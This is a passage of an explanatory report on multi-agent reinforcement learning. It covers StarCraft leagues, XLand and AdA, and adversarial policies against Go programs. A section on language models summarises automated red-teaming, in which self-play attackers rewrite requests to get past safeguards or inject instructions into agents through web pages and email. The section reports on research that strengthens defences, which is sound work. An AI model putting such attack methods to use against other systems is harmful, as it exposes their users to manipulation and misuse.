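Han and colleagues blame insufficient exploration. AlphaStar's league exploiters kept getting stronger even though they were reset to the imitated policy about every two days, which suggests they recovered quickly each time. Its main exploiters did less well and could rarely catch up with the main agents later in training. With Tencent's computing power, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to complete as many steps as AlphaStar's did in one training period. Shorter periods left Tencent's exploiters too weak to find anything useful. Tencent's imitated policy was also weaker than AlphaStar's,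 so each reset put its exploiters further behind.

The choice of race probably also limited variety. Han and colleagues checked AlphaStar's public games and found that its Zerg agent built only four kinds of units against other Zerg players. AlphaStar's league, despite its large computing resources, had also produced little variety in this match-up.

They made three main additions:

- *New exploiters.* Some started from policies that imitated a particular human strategy. Others continued from an earlier exploiter that still won 20 to 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, instead of going back to the beginning.
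- *Hand-written rules.* Six rules pushed the main agent towards sensible responses, such as preparing anti-aircraft units after seeing enemy aircraft.
- *A limit on change.* For the last 15 days, a penalty kept each agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier.

In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters made the main agent more robust, the rules helped slightly, and the limit on change helped a great deal. After training for up to 57 days on 144 graphics processors, the agent won 35 of 36 games against four players ranked Master or Grandmaster. This is a strong result, but 24 of the wins were against the two Master players, who normally played other races. One of the Grandmasters said the agent was poor at handling several things at once.

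The first version of the paper describes a different run, which lasted 33 days, used 288 graphics processors and processed data at about 1/50 of AlphaStar's rate. Han and colleagues left out league exploiters. They suspected, but did not test, that the same amount of extra self-play would have been about as useful. One strong exploiter in this run walled off its base and then attacked from the air. The main agent learned to counter this, and for a while it built anti-aircraft defences whenever any opponent walled off its base, before seeing any aircraft.

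TStarBot-X suggests that the general idea of a league spreads more easily than the exact recipe. Writing a program that chooses opponents by PFSP takes little effort. Getting a strong imitated policy and enough computing power to make exploiters useful is much harder, and Han and colleagues needed new methods to get around both problems. They released their code and trained networks, which made the next attempt easier. They also mention another group that used similar methods to train a Terran agent, which won some exhibition matches against professionals.

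These experiments were all run in StarCraft, however. Vinyals and colleagues argue that exploiters and PFSP can work in any multiplayer setting, but they acknowledge that AlphaStar's imitation stage needs many human examples and that choosing what to include in $z$ took knowledge of the game. Anyone using the whole method elsewhere would have to replace both.

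## Experiments on XLand and AdA

XLand is better evidence of general skill than AlphaStar because it was designed for breadth. The Capture the Flag agents and AlphaStar faced new maps and opponents, but their win conditions stayed the same. In XLand, the goal changed from task to task, and agents had to pursue goals they had never trained on.

### A world, a game and some co-players

Stooke and colleagues built each XLand task from three parts:

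- The *world* is a walled 3D landscape of floors and ramps, with movable cubes, pyramids, spheres and slabs. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or sends an object or player back to its starting point after a three-second absence.
- The *game* gives each player a goal. Players see their own goal but nobody else's.
- The *co-players* are one or two other agents, whose policies are part of the task. A game may be easy beside a co-player that stands still and very hard beside one that tags on sight.

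A goal is a logical formula made from 212 simple statements, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", one goal might be

$$
\begin{aligned}
g=\;&\big(\text{hold(me, purple sphere)}\wedge\text{near(me, yellow sphere)}\big)\\
&\vee\big(\text{near(me, yellow sphere)}\wedge\text{see(me, opponent)}\wedge\neg\,\text{hold(opponent, yellow sphere)}\big).
\end{aligned}
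$$

Each of the two large brackets is an *option*. Let $\phi_{ij}(s)$ be 1 if statement $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 if it is false. The reward is then

$$r_g(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s).$$

The minimum means that every statement in an option must be true, and the maximum means that satisfying one option is enough. Suppose an empty-handed player stands near the yellow sphere and can see an empty-handed opponent. The first option gives $\min(0,1)=0$ and the second gives $\min(1,1,1)=1$, so the reward is 1. The player earns this reward at every step while the goal holds, up to 900 times in a two-minute episode.

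Hide and seek needs only one statement per player. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is not to be seen. Other games give both players the same goal, or goals that only partly conflict. XLand is therefore closer to the research on cooperation that Critch hoped for than StarCraft or Capture the Flag are.

The network receives the goal as a formula encoded in a table of numbers, although DeepMind's announcement describes it as text. Stooke and colleagues designed part of the network around the formula's structure. The agents learned to follow instructions in a small, fixed code, which is much easier than following instructions in English.

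### Comparing scores across tasks

A player that starts beside the object it needs may collect nearly 900 points, while a player that has to win the object from a strong opponent may do well to get 20. Averaging such scores can be very misleading, as in this invented example:

| Task | Best known score | Agent A | Agent B | A, normalised | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 400 | 100% | 50% |
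| 2 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0% | 60% |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 0% | 60% |

A has the higher average score, 267 against 157, even though it fails two of the three tasks.

Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by an estimate of the best achievable score for that goal. They took the estimate from the Nash equilibrium among their trained agents, which is roughly the best mixture of those agents. They then sorted each agent's normalised scores from worst to best and recorded the percentiles from 0 to 50. An agent's 10th percentile is the score it equals or beats on about 90 per cent of tasks. In the example, A's median is 0 and B's is 60 per cent.

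One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as well at every percentile and better at at least one. Because the list of percentiles stops at the median, an agent that excels at 40 per cent of tasks and scores nothing on the rest gets no credit.

This is a demanding measure of breadth, but it scores agents relative to other agents trained by DeepMind. A score of 100 per cent doesn't mean perfect play or human-level performance, and an agent can exceed it.

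### Three processes, one inside another

The innermost process is ordinary RL, which updates an agent's network every few seconds as it plays its current tasks. The network separately estimates how much reward each option would bring. In one test, an agent was planning to put a black pyramid on an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and it did that instead.

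The second process, *dynamic task generation*, chooses the tasks. Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. Before training on a candidate task, the agent plays it ten times, and so does a control player that moves at random. Stooke and colleagues give some example thresholds. With these, the agent trains on a task only if the random player averages under 5 points, the agent beats it by more than 2 points every time, and the agent never scores above 450. Four invented candidates would fare like this:

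| Candidate task | Agent's scores | Random player's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sphere in the next room | 60 to 200 | 1 | accept |
| Stay near a cube that is already close | 800 to 900 | 600 | reject, too easy |
| Reach a pyramid at the top of a maze | 0 every time | 0 | reject, too hard |
| Carry a cube up one ramp | 500 to 700 | 2 | reject, already learned |

The best thresholds change as the agent improves, so PBT adjusted them over hours. A stronger agent replaced a weaker one only if it was at least as good at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. The replacement also inherited its current tasks.

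A third process replaced the whole population over days. Stooke and colleagues picked the best agent as the teacher for a new population and used *distillation*, in which a new network learns to choose actions with probabilities close to those of an older one. The new agents learned from both the teacher and reward for their first 4 billion steps, then from reward alone. The teacher also joined the pool of co-players, much as frozen players stayed in AlphaStar's league.

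The first two of five generations trained on an unusual reward, $|r_t-r_{t-1}|$, which gave an agent a point each time it made its goal true or false. Under the normal reward, an agent that has reached its goal may lose points by touching anything. The altered reward taught agents to keep changing things, which made it easier for them to discover what earned points.

### What the XLand agents could do

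According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, or about 850 years of play at normal speed. It practised on 3.4 million tasks, which combined roughly 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. This was a tiny sample of what XLand could generate. Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than $10^{16}$ layouts for a nine-by-nine-tile world and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games.

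They tested the agents on 11,746 generated tasks, using worlds and games that never came up in training:

| Measure | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median | 79% | 112% |

The first two generations of agents learned to score above zero on almost every task, and the next three learned to score well. The agents generalised to test tasks they could not have memorised, but the test games used the same statements, objects and controls as the training games, so the agents were mostly recombining familiar parts.

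DeepMind claims that the agents scored in every task a human could solve, despite the missing 5 per cent, because Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks on which no agent had ever scored and concluded that all were impossible. One contained a physics bug. The others required the agent to make a co-player hold something or stand on a particular floor, which is impossible only if the co-player won't cooperate. The claim also sets a low bar, since an agent counts as scoring if it is rewarded on a single step out of 900.

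More importantly, it covers only the generated tasks. Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, and the agents never scored on some of these:

- *Chasms.* The agent had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object. Instead it fell in and could not get out. No training world contained a place without an escape.
- *Several ramps.* Agents sometimes managed to build one ramp, by throwing a slab and freezing it where it landed, but failed when they needed more than one.
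- *Leading a co-player.* The co-player tried to stay near the agent, so the agent only had to walk to the right floor. It never experimented with the co-player's behaviour and so never found this out.

Chasms matter most for safety because agents that have never been able to make a permanent mistake have no reason to learn caution. Even agents that scored well on thousands of other tasks had not learned it.

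Further training fixed some of the failures. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent on each of some of the hand-designed tasks for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. Its average score rose from 39 to 77 per cent of the theoretical maximum, and it learned to lead the co-player. New agents with the same 30 minutes of training reached 9 per cent and scored nothing on most of the tasks. This is good evidence that broad training gave the original agent reusable skills, though that training was far longer, with 2,000 times as many steps in the final generation alone.

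Stooke and colleagues also studied cooperation by saving 13 versions of the agent during the last generation and matching them against one another in a form of *Chicken*. A player does best by dominating an opponent who gives way, but both get nothing if both try to dominate. Later versions cooperated more with copies of themselves and dominated early versions more. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to cooperate with a less capable partner. An agent that dominates weaker players is not very reassuring for people who worry about AI systems more capable than themselves, but the experiment provided evidence about how agents treat one another, which AlphaStar's win rates could not.

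### Which parts mattered

In a setup like that of the third generation, Stooke and colleagues removed components one after another and trained each version for 20 billion steps:

| Change | Approximate fall in 10th percentile score |
|---|---|
| Replace PBT with a plain search over eight agents | 20% |
| Also use a simpler network | a further 30% |
| Also train on unselected tasks | 65% |

It isn't entirely clear whether the last figure is relative to the full method or to the version before it. If all three are successive cuts, they leave about a fifth of the original score ($0.8\times0.7\times0.35\approx0.20$). Either way, dynamic task generation mattered most.

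It was also essential at the start. With the full method for the early generations, agents scored on 84 per cent of tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents trained without both task selection and the unusual reward learned nothing useful. Training in generations also helped. When the fourth generation kept training, the fifth overtook it in the same amount of time.

None of these ablations removed the co-players. Task selection gradually picked stronger opponents and more competitive games, so other agents were part of the curriculum, but nobody measured how much they contributed. Filtering out tasks that are too easy or too hard makes just as much sense for a single player. XLand is therefore strong evidence for choosing tasks automatically, but weaker evidence that multi-agent training produces general skill.

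### A small network and a lot of computing

By outside estimates, XLand's network has about 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and took about $7.8\times10^{22}$ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) to train. The parameter estimate is plausible, since most of the network's layers are only 256 units wide.

The compute figure is much less certain because it depends on a guess that 32 agents trained at once. The plain search that replaced PBT in the ablation used eight agents, which suggests that the PBT population in that experiment was also eight. If the main run used eight too, and the rest of the estimate is right, the total falls to about $2\times10^{22}$.

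GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and took about $3.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train. It was about 50,000 times as large as XLand's network but used only four times as much computing, or 16 times if the population was eight. XLand's computing went into a very large amount of play by a very small network.

GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject, while the XLand agents could move coloured objects around a simulated world. Anyone in 2021 who wanted the most general capability from a given amount of computing would have done better with a language model. This counts against the idea that XLand brought general AI much closer by itself, though its methods might have been useful to people building other systems.

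### From XLand to AdA

AdA, the 2023 successor, was much larger and had a different aim. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team describes it as a step towards an RL foundation model, a network trained broadly enough to adapt quickly to many new tasks.

| | XLand agents | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | recurrent network, which carries a running summary forward | Transformer, which can look back at individual past moments |
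| Total parameters | about 3.5 million (outside estimate) | up to 533 million |
| Rules of the world | the same in every task | different between tasks and sometimes hidden |
| Task selection | thresholds tuned by PBT | estimated room for improvement |
| Players in the main tests | two or three | one |

AdA kept XLand's worlds, goals and first-person view. It also kept distillation, with a smaller network as the teacher, but dropped population-based training and the reward for switching a goal on and off.

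The main addition was *production rules*. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube takes their place. If the rule is hidden and the agent needs a purple cube, it has to experiment, and the wrong combination may destroy an object it needs.

AdA gets several attempts at a task, called *trials*, each lasting between 10 and 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Its network stays fixed throughout, so it can improve only by using what it remembers. Training on many such tasks teaches the agent a general way of learning new ones, which is called *meta-reinforcement learning*. AdA can also see its most recent reward, whereas the XLand agents had to judge from the picture whether they had succeeded.

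The program selected tasks by *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best score it could have achieved. In the main version, the program kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent only on those. A new random task replaced the archived task with the lowest estimated regret if its own estimate was higher. Regret is zero both for tasks the agent already does as well as possible and for impossible tasks.

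### Learning within minutes

With more trials, AdA improved on over 80 per cent of generated test tasks, and the largest gain came between one trial and two. On a hand-designed task where combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear, it first tried different combinations, then repeated the successful one more efficiently. After eight trials, or at most about five minutes of experience, AdA did almost as well as a version with extra training on the test tasks.

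On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA's median score rose with practice at least as steeply as that of human players. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the similar rate of improvement is more informative than the difference in scores. Unlike the human players, AdA could not solve a task that required using one object to move another, probably because such situations are extremely rare in XLand. It did solve one task that people could not, probably because the task demanded very fine control.

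Memory and task selection were both important. A plain recurrent network could not adapt in these tasks. Adding *attention*, which lets the network look up particular past moments, recovered most of the Transformer's performance. Selecting tasks by regret worked best, especially when agents had many trials. A simpler filter, based on XLand's, also beat random selection by a wide margin.

The Adaptive Agents Team then increased three things:

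| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the Transformer | 6 million | 265 million |
| Length of memory | 600 steps | 4,200 steps |
| Available training tasks | 200 million | 25 billion |

All three improved the results, mostly on the tasks where the agents did worst. Larger networks also gained more from the larger set of tasks. For network size and memory, performance followed a smooth curve roughly like those researchers had found for language models, where each doubling brings a fairly predictable gain. This is probably AdA's most important result for the debate about capabilities, because a method that keeps improving with scale is far more useful to a large company than one that soon levels off.

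There are reasons for caution, however. The developers ran each setting only once, because results varied little between runs. They also used the same small teacher for networks of every size. Once they accounted for the computation used, the largest network was not always the best choice. All the tests took place in XLand, so they don't show whether the method would scale as well elsewhere.

The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls AdA the state of the art in meta-RL, three years after its release. This could be because AdA was a lasting advance, or because few groups could afford to compete with it or thought it worthwhile.

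### How much of AdA was multi-agent

The comparison with people and most of the ablations used a version of AdA that trained and played alone. The Adaptive Agents Team trained a second version on a mix of single-player tasks and two-player tasks where both players had the same goal. Its partners came from a form of fictitious self-play.

With practice, this second version improved on almost 90 per cent of its test tasks. Two copies of it learned to divide up the work, for example when they had to keep passing objects over a wall. On 216 tasks that one player could complete alone, two copies did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random. The Adaptive Agents Team took this as evidence that the copies were sharing the work. But a random partner can get in the way, which may explain some of the difference. A partner that stood still would have made a fairer comparison.

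None of these two-player tasks were competitive, so learning opponents, which drove AlphaStar's league, played no role. The Adaptive Agents Team still suggests that multi-agent systems may be important for scaling up adaptive agents, because such systems have no fixed limit on complexity. AdA's experiments did not test this idea, which also motivated earlier work on autocurricula. They did show that, at least in XLand, an agent can learn to adapt within minutes without other agents to learn from. Because AdA's main results did not depend on other players, a critic who cites it as a product of multi-agent RL would have to base that claim on what it inherited from XLand.

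## Tests of whether self-play and leagues make agents robust

The clearest safety benefit claimed for DeepMind's multi-agent work concerns AlphaStar's league, where exploiter agents kept looking for weaknesses in the main agents. DeepMind suggested that this kind of training could make AI systems safer in fields such as energy. If so, a league-trained agent should be hard to beat even for an opponent who studies it closely. Researchers have tested this by having strong players face the same agent repeatedly and by training new programs solely to beat it.

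### AlphaStar's losses

The January 2019 AlphaStar lost one of its eleven games against professionals. It had beaten MaNa 5–0 in December, and he got a rematch during the livestream of the announcement, as GamesBeat reported. He won it against a new prototype that saw only what was on the screen and had to move the camera. DeepMind had trained the prototype for seven days, and agents of this type rated above 7,000 on its internal leaderboard, well above MaNa.

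The agent may have lost because the camera made the game harder, because a week of training was too short, or because MaNa had had several weeks to think about his five defeats. In December he could not learn much about any single opponent, because DeepMind drew its agents from the best mixture in the league and used none of them twice. One game can't separate these explanations, but it is a reason not to trust internal ratings too much, since they mostly reflect games against other agents.

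In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a 2023 paper from Tencent, Huang, Wu and colleagues examined the games DeepMind had released. They found that Grandmaster players had easily beaten the October version of AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with armed towers. They attribute these losses to poor scouting, meaning that AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was doing.

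Agents in DeepMind's January league favoured cannon rushes early in training and later dropped them. If the October league went through a similar phase, its main agent had faced the attack many times in training and still could not reliably defend against it when people used it.

### Better exploiters in ROA-Star

Huang and colleagues tried to fix these problems in a new StarCraft II agent, ROA-Star. They first rebuilt AlphaStar's league with less computing power and noticed that its exploiters became worse at beating the main agent as training went on. The main exploiters in DeepMind's original league had also struggled late in training. This could mean either that the main agent had no weaknesses left or that the exploiters had stopped finding them.

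ROA-Star's results suggest the second explanation. Its exploiters each practised one chosen strategy instead of searching freely, and came in two new kinds:

- Some started from the main agent's current network and practised a strategy with which it often won. They looked for mistakes in how it controlled its units.
- Others started from the imitated policy and practised a strategy that the main agent carried out badly. They looked for gaps in its strategic knowledge.

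Huang and colleagues also trained the agents to predict what the opponent was hiding, and rewarded scouting that improved the prediction. They then compared ROA-Star with their copy of AlphaStar after ten days of training on the same hardware. Each main agent played 100 games against every player in both leagues:

| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70% | 84% |
| Win rate against its most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |

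The copy of AlphaStar played well on average, yet one opponent beat it 99 times in 100. DeepMind's own agent trained for much longer and with more computing power, so it may not have had such a serious weakness. Still, the result shows that league training can produce an agent that plays well on average but loses almost every game to a particular opponent.

In shorter, five-day tests, the lowest win rate was 6 per cent for the basic league and 50 per cent for ROA-Star. Adding only the new exploiters, or only the prediction and scouting, raised the basic league's figure to about 20 per cent. So the new exploiters improved robustness, and teaching the agent to find out what its opponent was doing helped about as much.

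Three professionals then played 20 games each against ROA-Star, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star drew 10–10 with two of them and beat the third 12–8. It did better at the start, winning a best-of-five match against each player. It must therefore have won at least three of the first five games against each of the two players who drew with it, and at most seven of the last fifteen.

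Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that could consistently beat ROA-Star. That is a good result, but 20 games may have been too few to find such a strategy. The testers who learned to beat DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents on a single map had hours to practise.

### Training an opponent to beat one agent

A program can practise against a fixed agent for much longer than a person can. An *adversarial policy* learns, through ordinary RL, to beat one particular victim that has stopped learning. AlphaStar's main exploiters learned to beat the main agents in much the same way, except that the main agents kept learning too. The amount of training an adversary needs is a useful measure of how exploitable its victim is.

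In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. Czempin and Gleave (2022) summarise the results in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. The adversaries needed only 3 per cent as many training steps as the original self-play. In one game, the adversary had to stop the victim from getting past. The adversary fell over and curled into a ball, which would hardly trouble a normal opponent but made the victim unstable.

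Gleave and colleagues then trained the victim against this adversary. The victim learned to cope with it, but became worse against normal opponents and could still be beaten by a new adversary trained in the same way. Bansal and colleagues had already trained their agents against older versions of themselves, so this kind of training is evidently not enough to make agents robust.

A league adds more varied opponents. Czempin and Gleave tested whether this variety helps by training one agent against a population of opponents, an idea they took from DeepMind's Capture the Flag work. The opponents differed only in their random starting weights, without evolving rewards or AlphaStar's special roles.

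In Laser Tag, a small grid game, a new adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform a self-play agent that had trained for 25 million. An adversary needed almost twice as many steps to outperform an agent that had trained with 80 opponents. But because those opponents also had to be trained, this defence required 81 times as much training as self-play. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat these agents too.

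The trade-off was much better in a second game, Simple Push, in which one player has to work out which of two landmarks the other is heading for. Training against two opponents protected the victim about as much as training against sixteen, and adversaries needed at least as much training as the victim to outperform it. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the necessary population size depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. If so, StarCraft would need a large population, because it allows a great many.

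They also point out that a defender can sometimes limit an attacker's practice, for example by restricting access to an online service. In that case, even doubling the training an attacker needs could be worthwhile. Their experiments are probably the most direct evidence that training with a population makes agents harder to exploit, although both games are far simpler than any DeepMind used.

### Superhuman Go programs

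The simulated robots were not very good players, so better agents might have had fewer weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by attacking KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level. The adversary won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo, but lost to human amateurs. It led KataGo into serious blunders, mostly by exploiting its inability to judge ring-shaped groups of stones. Human experts learned to exploit the same weakness without a computer's help.

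KataGo learned through self-play, without exploiters. Its training opponent shared its blind spots, so training did little to correct its play in positions that both sides misjudged. AlphaStar's league included exploiters to help correct such errors. This first Go result therefore supports the use of leagues more than it counts against them.

Later results are more troubling. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and then trained new adversaries against the defended programs. KataGo searches ahead before choosing a move, and this search is measured in *visits*. About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

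| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on trap positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on trap positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence by starting some training games from positions based on the original attack. The December 2023 version no longer lost to the original adversary, but the new adversary in the table found a completely different weakness, using 6 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. The last defence replaced the usual network with a transformer and also failed, which suggests that the type of network did not cause the problem.

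The nine-round defence resembles a small league. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. By the end, it could beat all the earlier adversaries, so it had not forgotten how to counter them. But the final adversary could still beat it, after training with about a quarter of the total computing used to train the defended KataGo.

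Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. Using less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing, it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence had made attacks harder, at least when KataGo had time to search.

Tseng and colleagues used only one adversary at a time and started each from the previous one, so all nine used variations of the same attack. AlphaStar's league had several exploiters and regularly reset them to the policy learned by imitation, which gave them a better chance of finding new strategies. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness and think that populations like AlphaStar's may be more robust, but they did not train one.

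Even so, the nine rounds suggest that leagues may struggle to make agents robust. A person who understands the original attack can easily defend against all the variations, but KataGo had to learn them more or less separately. If an agent generalises this badly, exploiters have to find a very large number of attacks before it becomes safe. In the Go experiment, training the adversaries to find attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

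### Attackers and defenders in language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem. They train a model to resist known ways of getting around its safeguards, and then people find new ones. Since 2025, several groups have trained an attacker and a defender together so that the attacks change as the defences improve.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and another model judges the result. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those, so it can't win by refusing everything.

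Liu and colleagues base the method on a zero-sum game,

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A,y_D)\right],$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's policies, $y_A$ is the attacker's prompt, $y_D$ is the reply, and $r$ is the judge's score, which is negative for a harmful reply. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium every reply is safe. The idea is that the defender can always refuse and score 0. If some prompt led to a reply scoring −0.5, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing it. The players would therefore not have been at an equilibrium.

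The proof assumes that the judge is right about what is harmful, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. The experiments are more informative. The table gives the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts, along with scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow ordinary instructions:

| Model | Attack success before | After | AlpacaEval before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
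| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 87% | 54% | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86% | 49% | 33.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74% | 37% | 36.9 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68% | 21% | 24.7 | 21.4 |

The models improved by a relative average of 33 to 45 per cent across nine measures of how well they refused harmful requests. The Qwen models kept or slightly improved their general ability, while Llama's fell. The largest Qwen model avoided a decline only with extra training on ordinary answers. Without it, the model's AlpacaEval score dropped to 21.0.

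Jaques (2025), a co-author of the method, reports a much larger reduction in harmful outputs, 95 per cent, with 5 per cent more refusals, in the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*. This seems to refer to Llama's results on plain harmful requests, where the failure rate was already low and fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. Llama's average improvement was 45 per cent.

Much of the gain came from ordinary safety training. When Liu and colleagues trained the largest Qwen model only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks, the success rate in the table fell from 74 to about 50 per cent. Self-play lowered it further, to 37 per cent. Across all the safety benchmarks, they report an additional improvement from self-play of about 17 per cent.

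The self-play attacker did produce more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic 86 per cent of the time, while the self-play attacker used no tactic more than 30 per cent of the time. An autocurriculum should have this effect, because an attack stops being useful once the defender has learned to resist it.

But the defended models were still vulnerable to attackers that could adapt. One automated system that plans attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded against the largest Qwen model 76 per cent of the time before training and 66 per cent afterwards. Another system's success rate fell from 22 to 11 per cent. As in Go, training made new attacks less successful but did not stop them.

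A method called ARLAS is closer to a league. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to protect agents from *prompt injection*, in which text on a web page or in an email contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. The agent trains against all earlier versions of the attacker, each chosen equally often, which stops it from forgetting old defences. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, much like a main exploiter.

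ARLAS made attacks less successful and agents better at completing their tasks. It is a model C on Hendrycks and Mazeika's chart, because safety and capability rose together. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* likewise reports a defender that is more helpful and more resistant to attacks. Its attacker became a strong general tool for testing other models, which is useful to safety researchers but could also help people misuse those models.

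More papers are using similar methods. *MAGIC* (2026) trains the attacker and defender in turn and includes harmless instructions to protect general ability. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends the approach to agents that use tools. It also includes a comparison with a fixed attacker, which is essential for working out how much the defender gains from an attacker that keeps learning.

OpenAI has used the approach in models it sells. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses before a model's wider release. The attacker learned through self-play RL against a varied group of defenders, according to The Hacker News (2026), and OpenAI then used it in training GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of direct prompt injection, Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which was four months older. This is a large improvement, but the test compared two different models, so it doesn't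 show how much GPT-Red contributed.

Sol was also one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, which shows that resistance to prompt injection is only one part of safety.

### How large the gain is, and whether it needed DeepMind

In the language-model experiments with a suitable baseline, the measured benefit of a learning attacker is moderate, and Liu and colleagues' 17 per cent is a better estimate of it than the 95 per cent in Jaques's talk. In games, varied opponents can make an attack take roughly twice the resources or somewhat more, but determined adversaries usually still win. None of the experiments here trained a new adversary against DeepMind's final AlphaStar, so its robustness to such an attack is unknown.

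The case that this gain depended on DeepMind is weak. Liu and colleagues build on classical game theory and earlier self-play with language models, and do not present AlphaStar or PBT as the source of their method. Wang, Li and colleagues mention both as background, but credit their population method to 1997 work by Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew. ARLAS chooses among past attackers with equal probability, which is also close to fictitious play, a method from 1951. OpenAI had its own experience with self-play from Dota 2 and hide-and-seek.

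DeepMind can claim more credit for the work of Czempin and Gleave, who adapted its population method to study robustness, and for ROA-Star, which improves directly on AlphaStar's league. Jaques's talk lists her as working at Google DeepMind, and ARLAS has two co-authors who worked there too. These personal links make some influence plausible, but they don't show that language models would be less safe today if DeepMind had never built AlphaStar.

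## What later systems took, and what others found independently

A shared author or a citation can easily be mistaken for influence, so the links between DeepMind's projects and later systems need grading by how good the evidence is:

- *Stated use:* the later developers say they used or adapted the method.
- *Background citation:* they mention the earlier work without saying that they took anything from it.
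- *Shared people:* somebody worked on both.
- *Resemblance:* the two merely look alike.

The clearest cases of stated use come from self-driving cars, air combat and drone racing, and none of them involves a language model.

### Waymo's pedestrian detectors

DeepMind and Waymo, a self-driving car company also owned by Alphabet, used population-based training (PBT) on a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists (Chen, 2019, *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*). The network had to keep its *recall*, the share of real pedestrians it finds, above 99 per cent while raising fewer false alarms. Ordinary training can't optimise for this target directly, but PBT can use it to select networks.

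The PBT-trained network raised 24 per cent fewer false alarms than its hand-tuned equivalent. If a detector correctly found 9,900 pedestrians and raised 1,000 false alarms, cutting the false alarms to 760 would increase its *precision*, the share of its detections that are real, from 91 to 93 per cent. Training on the schedule that PBT found also produced better results than Waymo's previous network, with half the training time and computing.

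Waymo's engineers had to adapt the method. PBT required re-evaluating every network every 15 minutes, so they spread the work over hundreds of machines in Google's data centres. PBT also tended to discard networks that would have done better later. To counter this, the engineers let networks compete only within separate subgroups and gave unusual networks an advantage.

Chen reports that Waymo built PBT into its own software and applied it to many other models. HotHardware's *Waymo And DeepMind Collaborate To Teach Self-Driving Cars Like Video Game AI* lists networks that detect lane markings and vehicles, and others that check the labels on training data.

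Waymo's use of PBT is stated, and DeepMind researchers were involved. Oriol Vinyals, AlphaStar's lead researcher, contributed, and Max Jaderberg advised. But Waymo's networks never acted in a shared environment, so the case is not evidence about multi-agent learning. HotHardware's headline is also a little misleading, because PBT didn't start as a game method. Chen compares PBT only with hand-tuning and random search, so Waymo might have got much of the same gain from another automated search method.

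### A league for fighter jets

In August 2020 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16s against one another. The eight teams ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm. According to DARPA (2020), they had spent less than a year on their agents. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won. Its agent then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

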